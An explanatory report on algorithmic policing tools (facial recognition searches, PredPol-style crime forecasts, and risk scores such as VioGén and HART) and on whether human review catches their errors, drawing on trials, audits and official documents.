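# Algorithmic prediction and identification in policing, and whether human review corrects their errors

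## What is claimed for human review in algorithmic policing

Police forces use algorithms to forecast where crime will happen, to score people for the risk that they will offend or come to harm, and to match faces against collections of police photographs. All of these tools make mistakes, which can send a patrol to the wrong street or, if a face is wrongly matched, put an innocent person in a cell. Governments and police forces offer human review as the safeguard, meaning that a person checks the algorithm's output before police act on it.

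The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, claims that "no decisions are made by the algorithm" in the face search that British forces run through the Police National Database, a shared store of police intelligence. The claim appears in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search. Police make about 25,000 of these searches a month against some 19 million custody images, the photographs that officers take of people they detain. Under the rules, a trained user must check every possible match and an investigating officer must check it again. Both must also seek corroboration, meaning evidence linking the person to the offence that does not depend on the algorithm's output, before anyone takes an operational decision.

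On the same day, the Home Office published a guide for the public, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), which says that police "never rely solely on a machine". In a factsheet with the same title (2025), officials wrote that the technology "is not automated decision making". They repeated the assurance in a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), about the algorithm chosen for a new national matching service. London's Metropolitan Police made a similar promise about its street cameras in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (2026): "every alert is reviewed by trained officers before any action is taken".

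Two claims are made for human review: that a person always checks the algorithm's output, and that this check leads to fewer arrests of innocent people. The Home Office needed the second claim in December 2025, when testers at the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's current algorithm was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups in its results. Officials bought a new algorithm, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the ministry wrote that policing was confident its existing practices protected the public from the bias. The ministry gave no figure in these documents for how many wrong matches its operators and investigators reject. The Home Secretary did ask the police inspectorate to assess how well the safeguards work, so the ministry was treating the question as at least partly open.

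Some researchers have made the claim more cautiously. In *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, Iannacci and Karanasios (2026) drew on their work with English police forces to argue that these tools work best when officers combine the data with operational experience. They wrote that officers have to trust and mistrust a recommendation at the same time, which is difficult. Their study was still unpublished, so the article is more an informed opinion than a report of results.

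### Forecasts, scores and identifications

Predictive policing usually means using statistical forecasts of crime, by place or by person, to decide where police go or whom they watch. Perry, McInnis and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, defined it more widely in *Predictive Policing* (2013) to include statistical methods for solving past crimes. Preventive policing is older and broader. It covers any police action meant to stop an offence before it happens, with or without an algorithm, such as a constable standing outside a rowdy pub at closing time.

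The RAND researchers sorted the methods by what they predict: crimes, offenders, the identities of perpetrators, and victims. These four categories give a reviewer three kinds of output to check.

- A place forecast marks an area where the software estimates a raised risk of crime, often for a particular time of day.
- A personal risk score rates a named person's likelihood of offending, or of becoming a victim. Avon and Somerset Police, for example, use software called Qlik Sense to monitor the likelihood of reoffending.
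- An identification links an image of an unknown person to a known one.

An identification is right or wrong when the system makes it, because the two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Forecasts and scores are harder to fault because, as RAND notes, the algorithms predict the risk of events and not the events themselves. If a street with a high forecast has a quiet night, the forecast may have been wrong, the patrol may have deterred burglars, or the risk may really have been 10%, in which case nothing would happen nine times out of ten. So a reviewer looking at a single forecast often has nothing to check it against, though she may still spot bad data behind it. In RAND's example, burglaries that cluster between 7 and 8 in the morning may only have been discovered then, when the owners arrived.

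In August 2025, British ministers announced a national predictive policing prototype, with £4 million of initial funding and nationwide use planned by 2030. Iannacci and Karanasios describe it as combining crime mapping with analysis of behaviour patterns, using data from police, local councils and social services.

### How identification feeds prevention

Police often use face recognition to solve crimes after the fact, but they also use it for prevention, to decide whom to stop, watch or warn.

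In live facial recognition, police compare the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of faces to look for. Where police put the camera depends on where they expect crime. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a deployment at High Street, Ilford, on 6 January under the heading "Crime Hotspot". It lasted six hours, with 16,843 faces on the watchlist and an estimated 18,285 faces passing the camera. Computer Weekly reported that lawyers challenging the force in court argued that it had labelled very large parts of London as hotspots. They also argued that it used the hotspot justification for the vast majority of its deployments and its two other permitted justifications only a handful of times. The force won the case. It has since planned fixed cameras for the West End and Soho, which officers can reposition to "target emerging hotspots", Computer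 Weekly later reported.

Retrospective facial recognition, which searches a database for a face from an image recorded earlier, can serve the same end. Since October 2025, a police constable and an intelligence analyst in the West End have run a scheme alongside their ordinary duties to find the repeat offenders they believe commit a disproportionate share of local crime. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition as an intelligence-led approach to tackling crime hotspots* (2026) describes the scheme. Police tell camera operators, who work for the local authority or a private security company with about 60 cameras, which places and behaviour concern them. When operators see something suspicious, they try to film the person's face and clothing clearly and send the footage to the police. Officers review it and request a face search. If the search returns a name, they check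 it against other intelligence systems and with colleagues, write a report that links the person to known associates, and put the results into a briefing for patrols. Officers have read these briefings on their phones while looking for the people in them.

By May 2026 the pair had submitted about 100 searches, and most led to an identification that further checks confirmed. That count doesn't separate searches that returned nobody from searches where an officer rejected the result, so it doesn't measure how often the checks caught a mistake. Police made 12 arrests for breaches of community protection notices (orders to stop persistent antisocial behaviour) between October 2025 and May 2026, against seven in the previous twelve months. The College of Policing lists the scheme's purpose as "prevention" and its status as "untested", and the force concedes that other police activity in the area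 makes the effect hard to isolate. The scheme also set out to increase the use of these notices, and more notices mean more chances to breach one. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) lists the same purpose and status for Cheshire Constabulary's searches for theft suspects.

### How a face search works

The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective Facial Recognition* policy divides a search into nine stages. Leaving out the administrative ones, it goes roughly like this:

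1. Before anyone searches, the software converts each photograph in the library into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face.
2. An officer submits a probe image, such as a still from a shop camera or a doorbell. The software finds the faces in it and the user picks the one that matters.
3. The software makes a template of that face in the same way.
4. It compares the new template with every template in the library and gives each pair a similarity score. A higher score means that the two faces are more alike by the software's measure.
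5. It discards pairs whose score falls below the threshold, a cut-off that the people running the system have chosen.
6. A database search returns the remaining faces as a candidate list, with the most similar first. A live system sends an alert to officers nearby, with the camera image and the watchlist image to compare.

Police facial recognition systems use similarity thresholds between 0 and 1, and some live systems use 0.6, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST, 2026), which briefs members of the UK Parliament. The Ilford deployment used 0.64. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that the two faces belong to one person. Each company's algorithm has its own scale, so the same threshold can be strict on one and lax on another. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, therefore compared four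 commercial algorithms by aligning their false match rates instead of their raw scores. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly reports as matches.

In face recognition, a false positive is a reported match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to report a match when the right person is there. Raising the score threshold for a match produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. The police decide where to set it. Human review can help only with false positives, because reviewers see only the matches the system reports. If a wanted man walks past the camera and his score is below the threshold, the system sends no alert for anyone to review.

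The number of comparisons matters as much as the false match rate. If a search covers *N* images of other people and the false match rate at threshold *t* is FMR(*t*), then

expected false positives = *N* × FMR(*t*).

A false match rate of one in a million is safe enough for a phone, which compares one face with one stored face, but at that rate a single search of 19 million custody images would produce about 19 wrong candidates. In Ilford, comparing 18,285 faces with 16,843 watchlist entries took roughly 308 million comparisons, which at the same rate would have produced about 300 false alerts in six hours. Police therefore run live systems at a much lower false match rate. The worst-case figure in the Home Office's guide is a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert per passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000, or about one false match in 60 million comparisons.

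A candidate list can also mislead when the person in the probe image has never been in custody. The custody library then has no photograph of that person, so every face on the list is someone else's, but the closest match may still look very similar.

The measure of what reviewers add is the detection rate, the share of the algorithm's false positives that they reject. Call it *D*. The false positives that survive review are then

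*N* × FMR(*t*) × (1 − *D*).

Edakoth and colleagues showed pairs of faces to 801 people with no training in face comparison. At the strictest setting tested, these reviewers rejected about 80% of the false positives. If that rate held for a list of 19 wrong candidates, reviewers would accept about four, but this is only an illustration because the experiment used single pairs of good-quality photographs. Interpreting the detection rate also requires knowing how often reviewers reject correct matches, since someone who answered "different people" every time would score 100%.

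### Two meanings of "human intelligence"

The claim that human intelligence will catch the algorithm's errors can mean two things. It can mean that a person judges the output itself, as when an officer compares the two photographs and decides that the ears don't match. It can also mean that people gather information independently of the output, from witnesses, informants, alibis or records. Police usually use "intelligence" in something like the second sense. The RAND researchers used the word for tips from the public and from officers' interviews in the field.

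Under the Metropolitan Police policy, the person running the search must give each candidate "independent consideration", however high it ranks, and must record which features of the two faces look similar. Any candidate that passes this review goes to the investigating officer with a warning that the review is not an expert comparison. The investigator can then check police records, compare the match with the existing case file, and make local inquiries.

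Comparing faces and checking alibis fail for different reasons. Reviewers are least reliable when two strangers look very alike, and a search through millions of photographs is good at finding such strangers. If hospital records show that the man in the custody photograph was in surgery at the time of the robbery, they rule him out however similar the faces are. But an alibi takes time to check, and someone has to think it worth checking.

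There is some reason for optimism about human judgement alone. Reviewers can use marks, scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore, as Edakoth and colleagues point out, so a person and an algorithm won't always mistake the same lookalike for a match. The Home Office counts the operator's look and the investigator's look at the same pair of photographs as separate safeguards. The second look may well catch a careless error in the first, but it adds no new facts, so a resemblance that misled the operator may also mislead the investigator.

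The Home Office says that police treat a face match as intelligence, and in the West End scheme a match leads to an intelligence report. An officer who later finds that report and takes it as corroboration of the same identification has counted one match twice. Some less experienced investigators did not always understand the need for corroboration, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a press release from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS.

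### What has to happen for a check to correct an error

To correct an algorithm's mistake, a reviewer must be able to perceive the error or have other information that reveals it, and must be willing to disagree with the machine. The disagreement must also change what police do.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a team from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, proposed similar conditions for human oversight in general. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argued that a person can oversee a system effectively only with enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, intentions that fit the job, and the power to make a difference. Knowledge corresponds to perceiving the error, and power to having the disagreement count. Self-control and fitting intentions both affect whether a reviewer who could object will do so. Their argument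 is conceptual and doesn't show how often real reviewers meet these conditions. They found the existing research mixed, with operators catching automated errors in some settings and missing them in others.

Because all three conditions have to hold, the losses multiply:

P(correction) = P(error becomes apparent) × P(reviewer objects, given that it is apparent) × P(police change course, given an objection).

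If each of these is 80%, a made-up figure for the last two, the check corrects about 51% of errors. Without independent information, review can therefore do no better than the reviewer's score on a face-matching test, and the rest of the process can only lower that figure.

People sometimes fail to check for an error even when the information that would reveal it is readily available. West Midlands Police relied on output from Microsoft's Copilot assistant when it helped to keep supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The output included a past fixture against West Ham United that had never taken place, an error that was easy to check. Iannacci and Karanasios recount that senior officers repeated the false information in safety meetings and in evidence to MPs. Copilot is a general-purpose chatbot, not a crime-forecasting tool,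 but the police used its output to support preventive action.

Reviewers' willingness to disagree with an algorithm is harder to secure, because a good algorithm can reduce it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough independent checking, and Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when a system is reliable. If the last 200 outputs were right, it's rational to give the next one less attention. They also warn that people may avoid an override, a decision to depart from the algorithm's output, if they have to file a report to justify it. The Metropolitan Police requires users who accept a match to write a report explaining why. Users inclined to reject one because of, say, poor lighting or an old photograph are expected to consider asking a specialist colleague for a second opinion first. That may save some correct matches, but it also makes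 it a little more trouble to act on a doubt.

Reviewers who are more willing to overrule an algorithm may also reject more of its correct outputs, which can make the combined system perform worse than the algorithm alone. In policing, a reviewer who rejects a correct identification could let a violent suspect walk past officers.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that doesn't work. On paper, British officers have real options to object. After a live alert, the officer on the street decides whether to approach the person, and an operator who rejects every face on a candidate list has nothing to pass on. Objecting effectively becomes harder once a name has been circulated. In the West End scheme, the patrol officer reading the briefing on a phone may never have seen the two photographs side by side, and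 if the analyst later changes her mind about a match she accepted, the correction has to reach everyone who has already read the briefing.

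## Forecasts of where crime will happen

An officer can check a face match by comparing two photographs, but a forecast of where crime will happen gives her only a map. PredPol marked small boxes on that map where it estimated the risk of crime would be highest during the coming shift. It became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The software grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Unusually for the industry, its founders had published the algorithm in a scientific journal, so outsiders could test it.

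### How the software ranks places

The method comes from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby for a while, and burglary follows a somewhat similar pattern: after one break-in, the same house and its neighbours face a higher risk for a time. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided police areas into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimated the crime rate in each box at time *t* as

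λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

The background rate μ is the box's long-run level of crime, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of records. The sum runs over every earlier crime in the box, with *tᵢ* as the time of crime *i*. Each crime adds a temporary rise that starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and as long as it is below 1, the chain of further crimes dies out. Statisticians call this a self-exciting point process, because each event makes further events more likely.

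Police records don't show which burglaries were aftershocks, so the software starts with guessed values for the three parameters. It uses them to calculate the probability that each crime was triggered by each earlier one, re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

Here is a small example with made-up values, θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day. Box A is a quiet street with a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, and burglars struck there two days ago and five days ago. Its rate today is

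0.01 + 0.02 × e^(−0.2) + 0.02 × e^(−0.5) = 0.01 + 0.0164 + 0.0121 = 0.0385.

Box B is a row of shops with a background rate of 0.03 and no recent crime to raise it. Box A ranks higher, so it gets the patrol. If nothing more happens in either box, A falls back below B in about four days. Even today, A's rate is equivalent to only about one crime every 26 days. The software's ranking of A as riskier than B can be correct even though no crime occurs in A on 96% of such days.

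Both halves of the formula seem to matter. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes an earlier test by Mohler on historical records, in which the full model beat versions that used only the fixed hotspots or only the aftershocks.

### The algorithm against human analysts

Mohler and his colleagues then compared the algorithm with crime analysts, who already did this job. In two divisions of Kent Police in England and one division in Los Angeles, an analyst and the algorithm each picked 20 boxes for every 12-hour shift. The researchers counted the crimes in boxes that officers had not been given, so that patrols couldn't distort the result.

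| Division | Crimes in the algorithm's boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes | Share expected from random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 1.0% |

The analysts did far better than chance in Kent, but the algorithm outperformed them everywhere, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on forecasts, mostly studying where prolific offenders lived, worked and met. The Los Angeles analysts spent an hour and a half to two hours a day and placed their boxes near clusters of recent crimes.

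That habit of following recent crime may explain much of the gap. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. Mohler and colleagues had presented the method as a way to anticipate hotspots that move, but its boxes moved much less than the analyst's. All three analysts' results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a simple map of the past seven days' crimes. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much the algorithm would add to a plain count of the past year's crimes, which would also have kept the boxes in place.

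The same team ran a field trial in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. The divisions' test periods partly overlapped and totaled 510 test days. Each day, the analyst and the algorithm both produced a map, and the researchers then chose at random which one the officers would get. The two maps looked identical apart from the position of the boxes, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. Once in a box, officers could do whatever police work they thought best.

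On the algorithm's days, every 1,000 extra minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that was a reduction of 4.3 crimes a week, or 7.4%. On the analysts' days, the estimated drop was about half as large and not statistically significant. This became the best-known result in favour of predictive policing, but the difference between the two estimated effects is smaller than its margin of error. In a later paper, two members of the team conceded that the data couldn't show a larger drop under the algorithm than under the analysts. Two of the researchers had also co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board.

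Patrol minutes are also a flawed measure of the effect, because the researchers randomised the maps but not how long officers spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, which is more common on days with little crime. That alone could explain some of the link between patrol and low crime. The randomised days allow a simpler comparison. Foothill division recorded 346 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. So the trial gives good evidence that the algorithm picked riskier boxes, but very little that its map led to less crime.

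### Tests in other cities

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model and tried it in 2012, in a trial that RAND evaluated. Three districts received monthly maps of blocks with a high predicted risk of property crime. Three matched districts ran the same kind of special operations, but used ordinary maps of where crimes had recently clustered. RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime more than the ordinary maps did, but with only six districts, the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. The police also didn't fully follow the design. They never held the monthly meetings meant to agree a common strategy, and the hours they put in fell by more than 60% over the trial.

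In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested three ways for police to use crime forecasts. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. Software called HunchLab picked three boxes on the map per district for each eight-hour shift, forecasting property crime for three months and then violent crime for three months. In one group, officers heard about the boxes at roll call. A second group also had a marked car to patrol the boxes, a third had an unmarked car instead, and the fourth carried on as usual without forecasts.

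The marked cars were associated with a 31% reduction in expected property crime in and around the boxes, and a 40% reduction in the eight hours afterwards. None of the other arrangements produced a meaningful reduction, and some of the results for violent crime showed an increase. The numbers of crimes were very small, though, and CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, rates the experiment "No Effects". Even if the 31% reduction is real, it is the effect of having a police car in a forecast area compared with having no dedicated car. A car sent to the places with the most crime the year before might have done just as well.

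Ratcliffe and his colleagues also checked the forecasts in districts where nobody was acting on them. The boxes and the cells around them covered 6.8% of the land and contained 13.9% of the property crimes, about twice the share expected by chance. The researchers had put the software at a disadvantage by requiring three boxes in every district, even the quiet ones.

The Markup's 2023 article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared 23,631 Geolitica forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018, with the crimes that people later reported. Each forecast specified a type of crime, a place and a shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%. For burglary, the rate was 0.1%.

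The Los Angeles and Plainfield analyses measured different things, so the second doesn't refute the first. The Los Angeles researchers measured the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes, while the reporters measured the share of boxes that contained a crime. In Southwest division, the algorithm picked about 4,680 boxes over 117 days, and 46 crimes fell inside them, or about one for every hundred boxes. By the reporters' measure, that algorithm failed about 99% of the time, even though it beat the analyst two to one. Plainfield's success rate was lower still, but its forecasts were harder to satisfy because each one specified the type of crime. The Markup didn't compare the forecasts with random boxes or an analyst's, so its figures can't show whether the software ranked places badly, but they do show that an officer who followed the map would nearly always have found nothing. Plainfield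 received about 80 forecasts a day and never recorded more than 22 crimes of any type in one day.

*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review, gathered 161 studies of place-based forecasting and found that only six had tested it in the field. Five of the six reported some benefit, usually for one combination of crime and police tactic. Only three checked whether crime had moved elsewhere, and the reviewers found no information about a control group in one of the others, although R Street Institute describes all six as randomised trials that accounted for such displacement. Of the 134 studies that tested an algorithm on past data, 130 reported favourable results, which the reviewers suspected was partly because journals prefer to publish positive results. The review excluded models that use police crime records alone, so the Los Angeles trial is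 not among the six.

American police have since moved away from forecasting as a separate product. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. SoundThinking, a police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it hadn't bought the crime prediction code. R Street Institute reports that forecasting is now part of broader systems that combine many kinds of police data. Britain, by contrast, is developing a national forecasting prototype that will combine data from the police and other public services. The 2024 review covered models of this kind, but only one of its six field tests was in Britain, where a scheme in Cardiff aimed to prevent injuries from violence.

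### When patrols produce the data

Police discover some crimes because they are patrolling where the crimes happen. If those crimes are added to the software's data, sending officers to a forecast area can produce records that later seem to support the forecast.

Suppose a police force has 1,000 patrols a month to divide between two districts. A patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. The force starts with 500 patrols in each, which find 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. It then divides the next month's patrols in proportion to those discoveries, so B gets 52.4%, which is the correct share. But B now produces more records both because it has slightly more crime and because more police are looking for crime there. Its share of the discoveries rises to 54.8%, and the force divides the following month's patrols accordingly. After ten such adjustments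 B has 72% of the patrols, and after two years it has 91%, even though the true rates are still 10% and 11%.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved a more general version in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, one officer visits one of two districts each day, with a probability that depends on all the crimes recorded so far. The district with the higher crime rate eventually gets all the patrols with probability 1, though old records slow the shift. If the two rates are identical, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records and chance in the early visits, so the force never learns that the rates are the same.

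Crimes that residents report weaken the loop considerably, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. With the rates in the example and equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. But the formula assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself with data from Oakland, California, it drifted away from the true rates even when the data included many reported crimes.

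The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in a few largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent police back to those neighbourhoods and targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would discover 20% more crime wherever they went, the forecasts concentrated further on the same places.

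PredPol objected in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it left drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair answer to the Oakland numbers, since burglary victims usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could check it against an independent survey. She added that willingness to report crime varies between neighbourhoods, so records of calls from the public are also biased.

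PredPol's founders had better evidence than a simulation. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days in the Los Angeles field trial. It found no significant difference in the proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests and crime were both about twice as high inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes. As a share of reported crimes in the boxes, arrests were about the same for both methods in two divisions and lower for the algorithm in Foothill, at 8.5% against 14.9% for the analysts.

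This is evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't show either set of arrests was fair, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. It lasted six to eight months in each division, and officers followed the analyst's map on about half of the days, so whatever they discovered on those days went into the same records that the algorithm used. The researchers thought pessimism might be warranted if police applied the method to arrests, or to offences where officers have more discretion.

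Patrols can also distort the records in the opposite direction. If a patrol deters burglars, police record fewer burglaries in the box and its forecast falls, even though the place would be just as risky without police. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the Shreveport experiment, lists this among the subjects future trials should examine.

### What a person can correct

The R Street Institute recommends that forecasts inform officers' judgement and never replace it. People know things that PredPol's formula leaves out. If detectives arrested a prolific burglar last night, the formula would still rank the street he targeted highly for days, but an analyst could move the box. The Kent analyst used this kind of knowledge. The analyst and the algorithm had only about 14% of their boxes in common, so combining their forecasts may have helped. But the trial kept them separate, and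 none of the experiments compared an algorithm's map with the same map after an analyst had corrected it.

In two of Shreveport's districts, a lieutenant and the crime analysts chose among the high-risk blocks each day, using recent crimes, interviews and a preference for places that police hadn't just visited. For the first four months, property crime there was 35% lower than in the comparison districts. In the third district, the lieutenant handed out the map with an emphasis on truancy and drugs, and crime didn't change significantly. This suggests that human judgement may help, but the first two districts also each used about 70% more officer hours and assigned the work to patrol cars that didn't answer routine calls. RAND couldn't determine which of these differences mattered.

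Analysts who adjust the map may bring back the errors that the algorithm avoided. The Los Angeles analysts moved their boxes towards the latest crimes, which made their forecasts less accurate. An analyst who edits the algorithm's map in the same way would probably make it less accurate too, while believing that she had improved it with fresher information.

Patrol officers can disagree more simply, by going somewhere else. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup that he didn't believe the department had used the software much, "if at all". Vehicle records showed officers in 129 of the 23,760 forecast locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote that officers routinely questioned the forecasts and thought their own experience led them to similar ones. In Philadelphia, observers on about 100 patrols saw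 that officers couldn't realistically stay inside boxes little bigger than a city block, in a city full of one-way streets. The software's developers had heard from another city that officers got bored with returning to the same place, so Ratcliffe and colleagues agreed to let the software vary the boxes slightly at random in the Philadelphia trial. They accepted slightly less accurate forecasts in the hope that officers would follow them.

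Officers who ignore a forecast correct an error only if the forecast was wrong. A quiet shift doesn't show that a box was a false positive, so researchers can't tell whether officers skip the bad boxes and visit the good ones. They therefore can't calculate a detection rate for individual boxes like the one for face matches.

Finding a crime in a forecast block doesn't show that the software works, either. Suppose a patrol finds a minor offence on 20% of its visits to ordinary blocks and 22% of its visits to forecast blocks. An officer who finds one in a forecast block may feel that the software was right, but she would have been almost as likely to find one elsewhere. The force would need about 6,500 visits to each kind of block to distinguish those rates reliably. A former Plainfield sergeant praised the software on Geolitica's website because a robbery had happened ten feet from a forecast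 location. With about 80 forecasts a day in a city of 54,000 people, some crimes will happen that close to a forecast location by chance.

Police managers and researchers can find errors that officers can't see from the street, because they can compare many boxes at once. They can withhold some forecasts from patrols and count what happens in those boxes, as the Kent trial did, or choose at random which places get extra police. They can also correct the feedback loop by leaving some of the crimes that patrols discover out of the forecasting data, as Ensign and colleagues proposed, and leaving out more where police go more often. For example, if 90% of patrols go to one of two districts, the force leaves out 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the researchers' simulations, this brought the forecasts back to around the true crime rates,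 though PredPol's remained noisy.

The correction depends on good records of where officers have been. When The Markup asked 38 police departments for such records, only two supplied any, and only Plainfield supplied more than a day's worth.

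## Risk scores for people and what happens when officials override them

A wrong risk score for a person can do more harm than sending a patrol to the wrong street, which wastes an hour. It can leave a woman without protection from a violent husband, or send police to the door of a man who was never going to hurt anyone. But an official checking a person's score has more information than an officer with a map, because she can interview the person, read the file and call people who know them. Many systems let officials override the score, and several studies have examined whether decisions improve when they do.

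### How designers build a score

The designers of a personal risk score start with records of people from some past period and choose an outcome to predict, such as a new offence within two years. They look for facts that were more common among the people who went on to have that outcome, and give each fact a weight. In the simplest kind of score, the software adds up the weights of the facts that apply to a new person:

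score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *xᵢ* is 1 if fact *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and *wᵢ* is its weight. Cut-offs then turn the total into a level such as "low" or "high".

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007. Police use it when a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the man, the woman's circumstances and any children. The software returns a risk level, which determines how much protection the police must give her. By January 2025, police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments for about 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

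The ministry keeps the current formula secret, but *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, describes how researchers built an earlier version. They took 3,907 cases from the autumn of 2015 and followed them until the end of April 2016, using 60% of the cases to build the model and 40% to test it. Experts then doubled the weights of 12 warning signs for homicide, such as death threats and extreme jealousy, and assigned a fixed three points if the man had a mental disorder. Total scores could range from 0 to about 77. Up to 9.353 points, the software returned "not appreciated", meaning a negligible risk. Low risk ended at 21.886, medium at 34.715 and high at 45.284, and anything above that was extreme. A single minor answer could therefore move a woman from low risk, at 21 points, to medium risk, at 22.

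Setting the cut-offs required judgment as well as statistics. The designers wanted few women in real danger to fall below the first cut-off, even if that meant many false positives, and most of the grave cases to score above medium. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available to protect them. Whether a woman was rated "medium risk" therefore depended on how many officers Spain could spare as well as on the danger she faced.

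The choice of outcome matters just as much. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) explains that VioGén estimates the risk of any new violence by the same man, including threats, psychological abuse and breaches of court orders. But researchers can count only the violence that police hear about. If a man hits his wife again and she tells nobody, the data show no new violence. Around 70% of the women killed by their partners in Spain had never filed a complaint, so police would usually have had no risk score for them.

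Past records have a similar weakness. The police manual for the form, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), lists the man's criminal or police record as an indicator. A man in a heavily patrolled district may build up a record faster than an equally violent man elsewhere, much as patrols distort the data used for street forecasts.

Durham Constabulary in England used a more complicated method for its Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, which Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) described in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. The tool sorted arrested people into three groups according to whether they were likely to commit a serious offence, only a less serious one, or none within two years. Its designers trained 509 decision trees on about 104,000 past custody records. Each tree used a series of questions, mostly about the suspect's criminal history,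 to assign the suspect to one of the groups, and the most common assignment became the forecast.

HART's designers treated labelling a future serious offender "low risk" as a much worse error than labelling a harmless person "high risk", so the tool produced more false positives to avoid missing serious offenders. Custody officers used the forecast to help decide who could join a programme that let suspects avoid prosecution if they met certain conditions. The officers made the final decision, and they had good reason to use their own judgment. HART relied on Durham's own records, so an officer might know about a suspect's violent past in another county that was missing from the tool's data. The force has since stopped using the tool.

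### Scores without a recommendation

An official can override a score only if the score comes with a recommendation. Chicago's police ranked people by their risk of involvement in gun violence in a Strategic Subject List, but had no clear plan for using it. The 2013 pilot version relied on whether someone had been arrested with people who later became homicide victims, or was linked to such victims through other arrests.

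*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, RAND, 2016) compared the 426 people on the pilot list with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Of 405 people killed in the city over the following year, three were on the list. That is far more than would be expected by chance, since the list covered fewer than one in 6,000 Chicagoans. But 423 of the 426 people on the list were not killed that year, and more than 99% of the victims were not on it.

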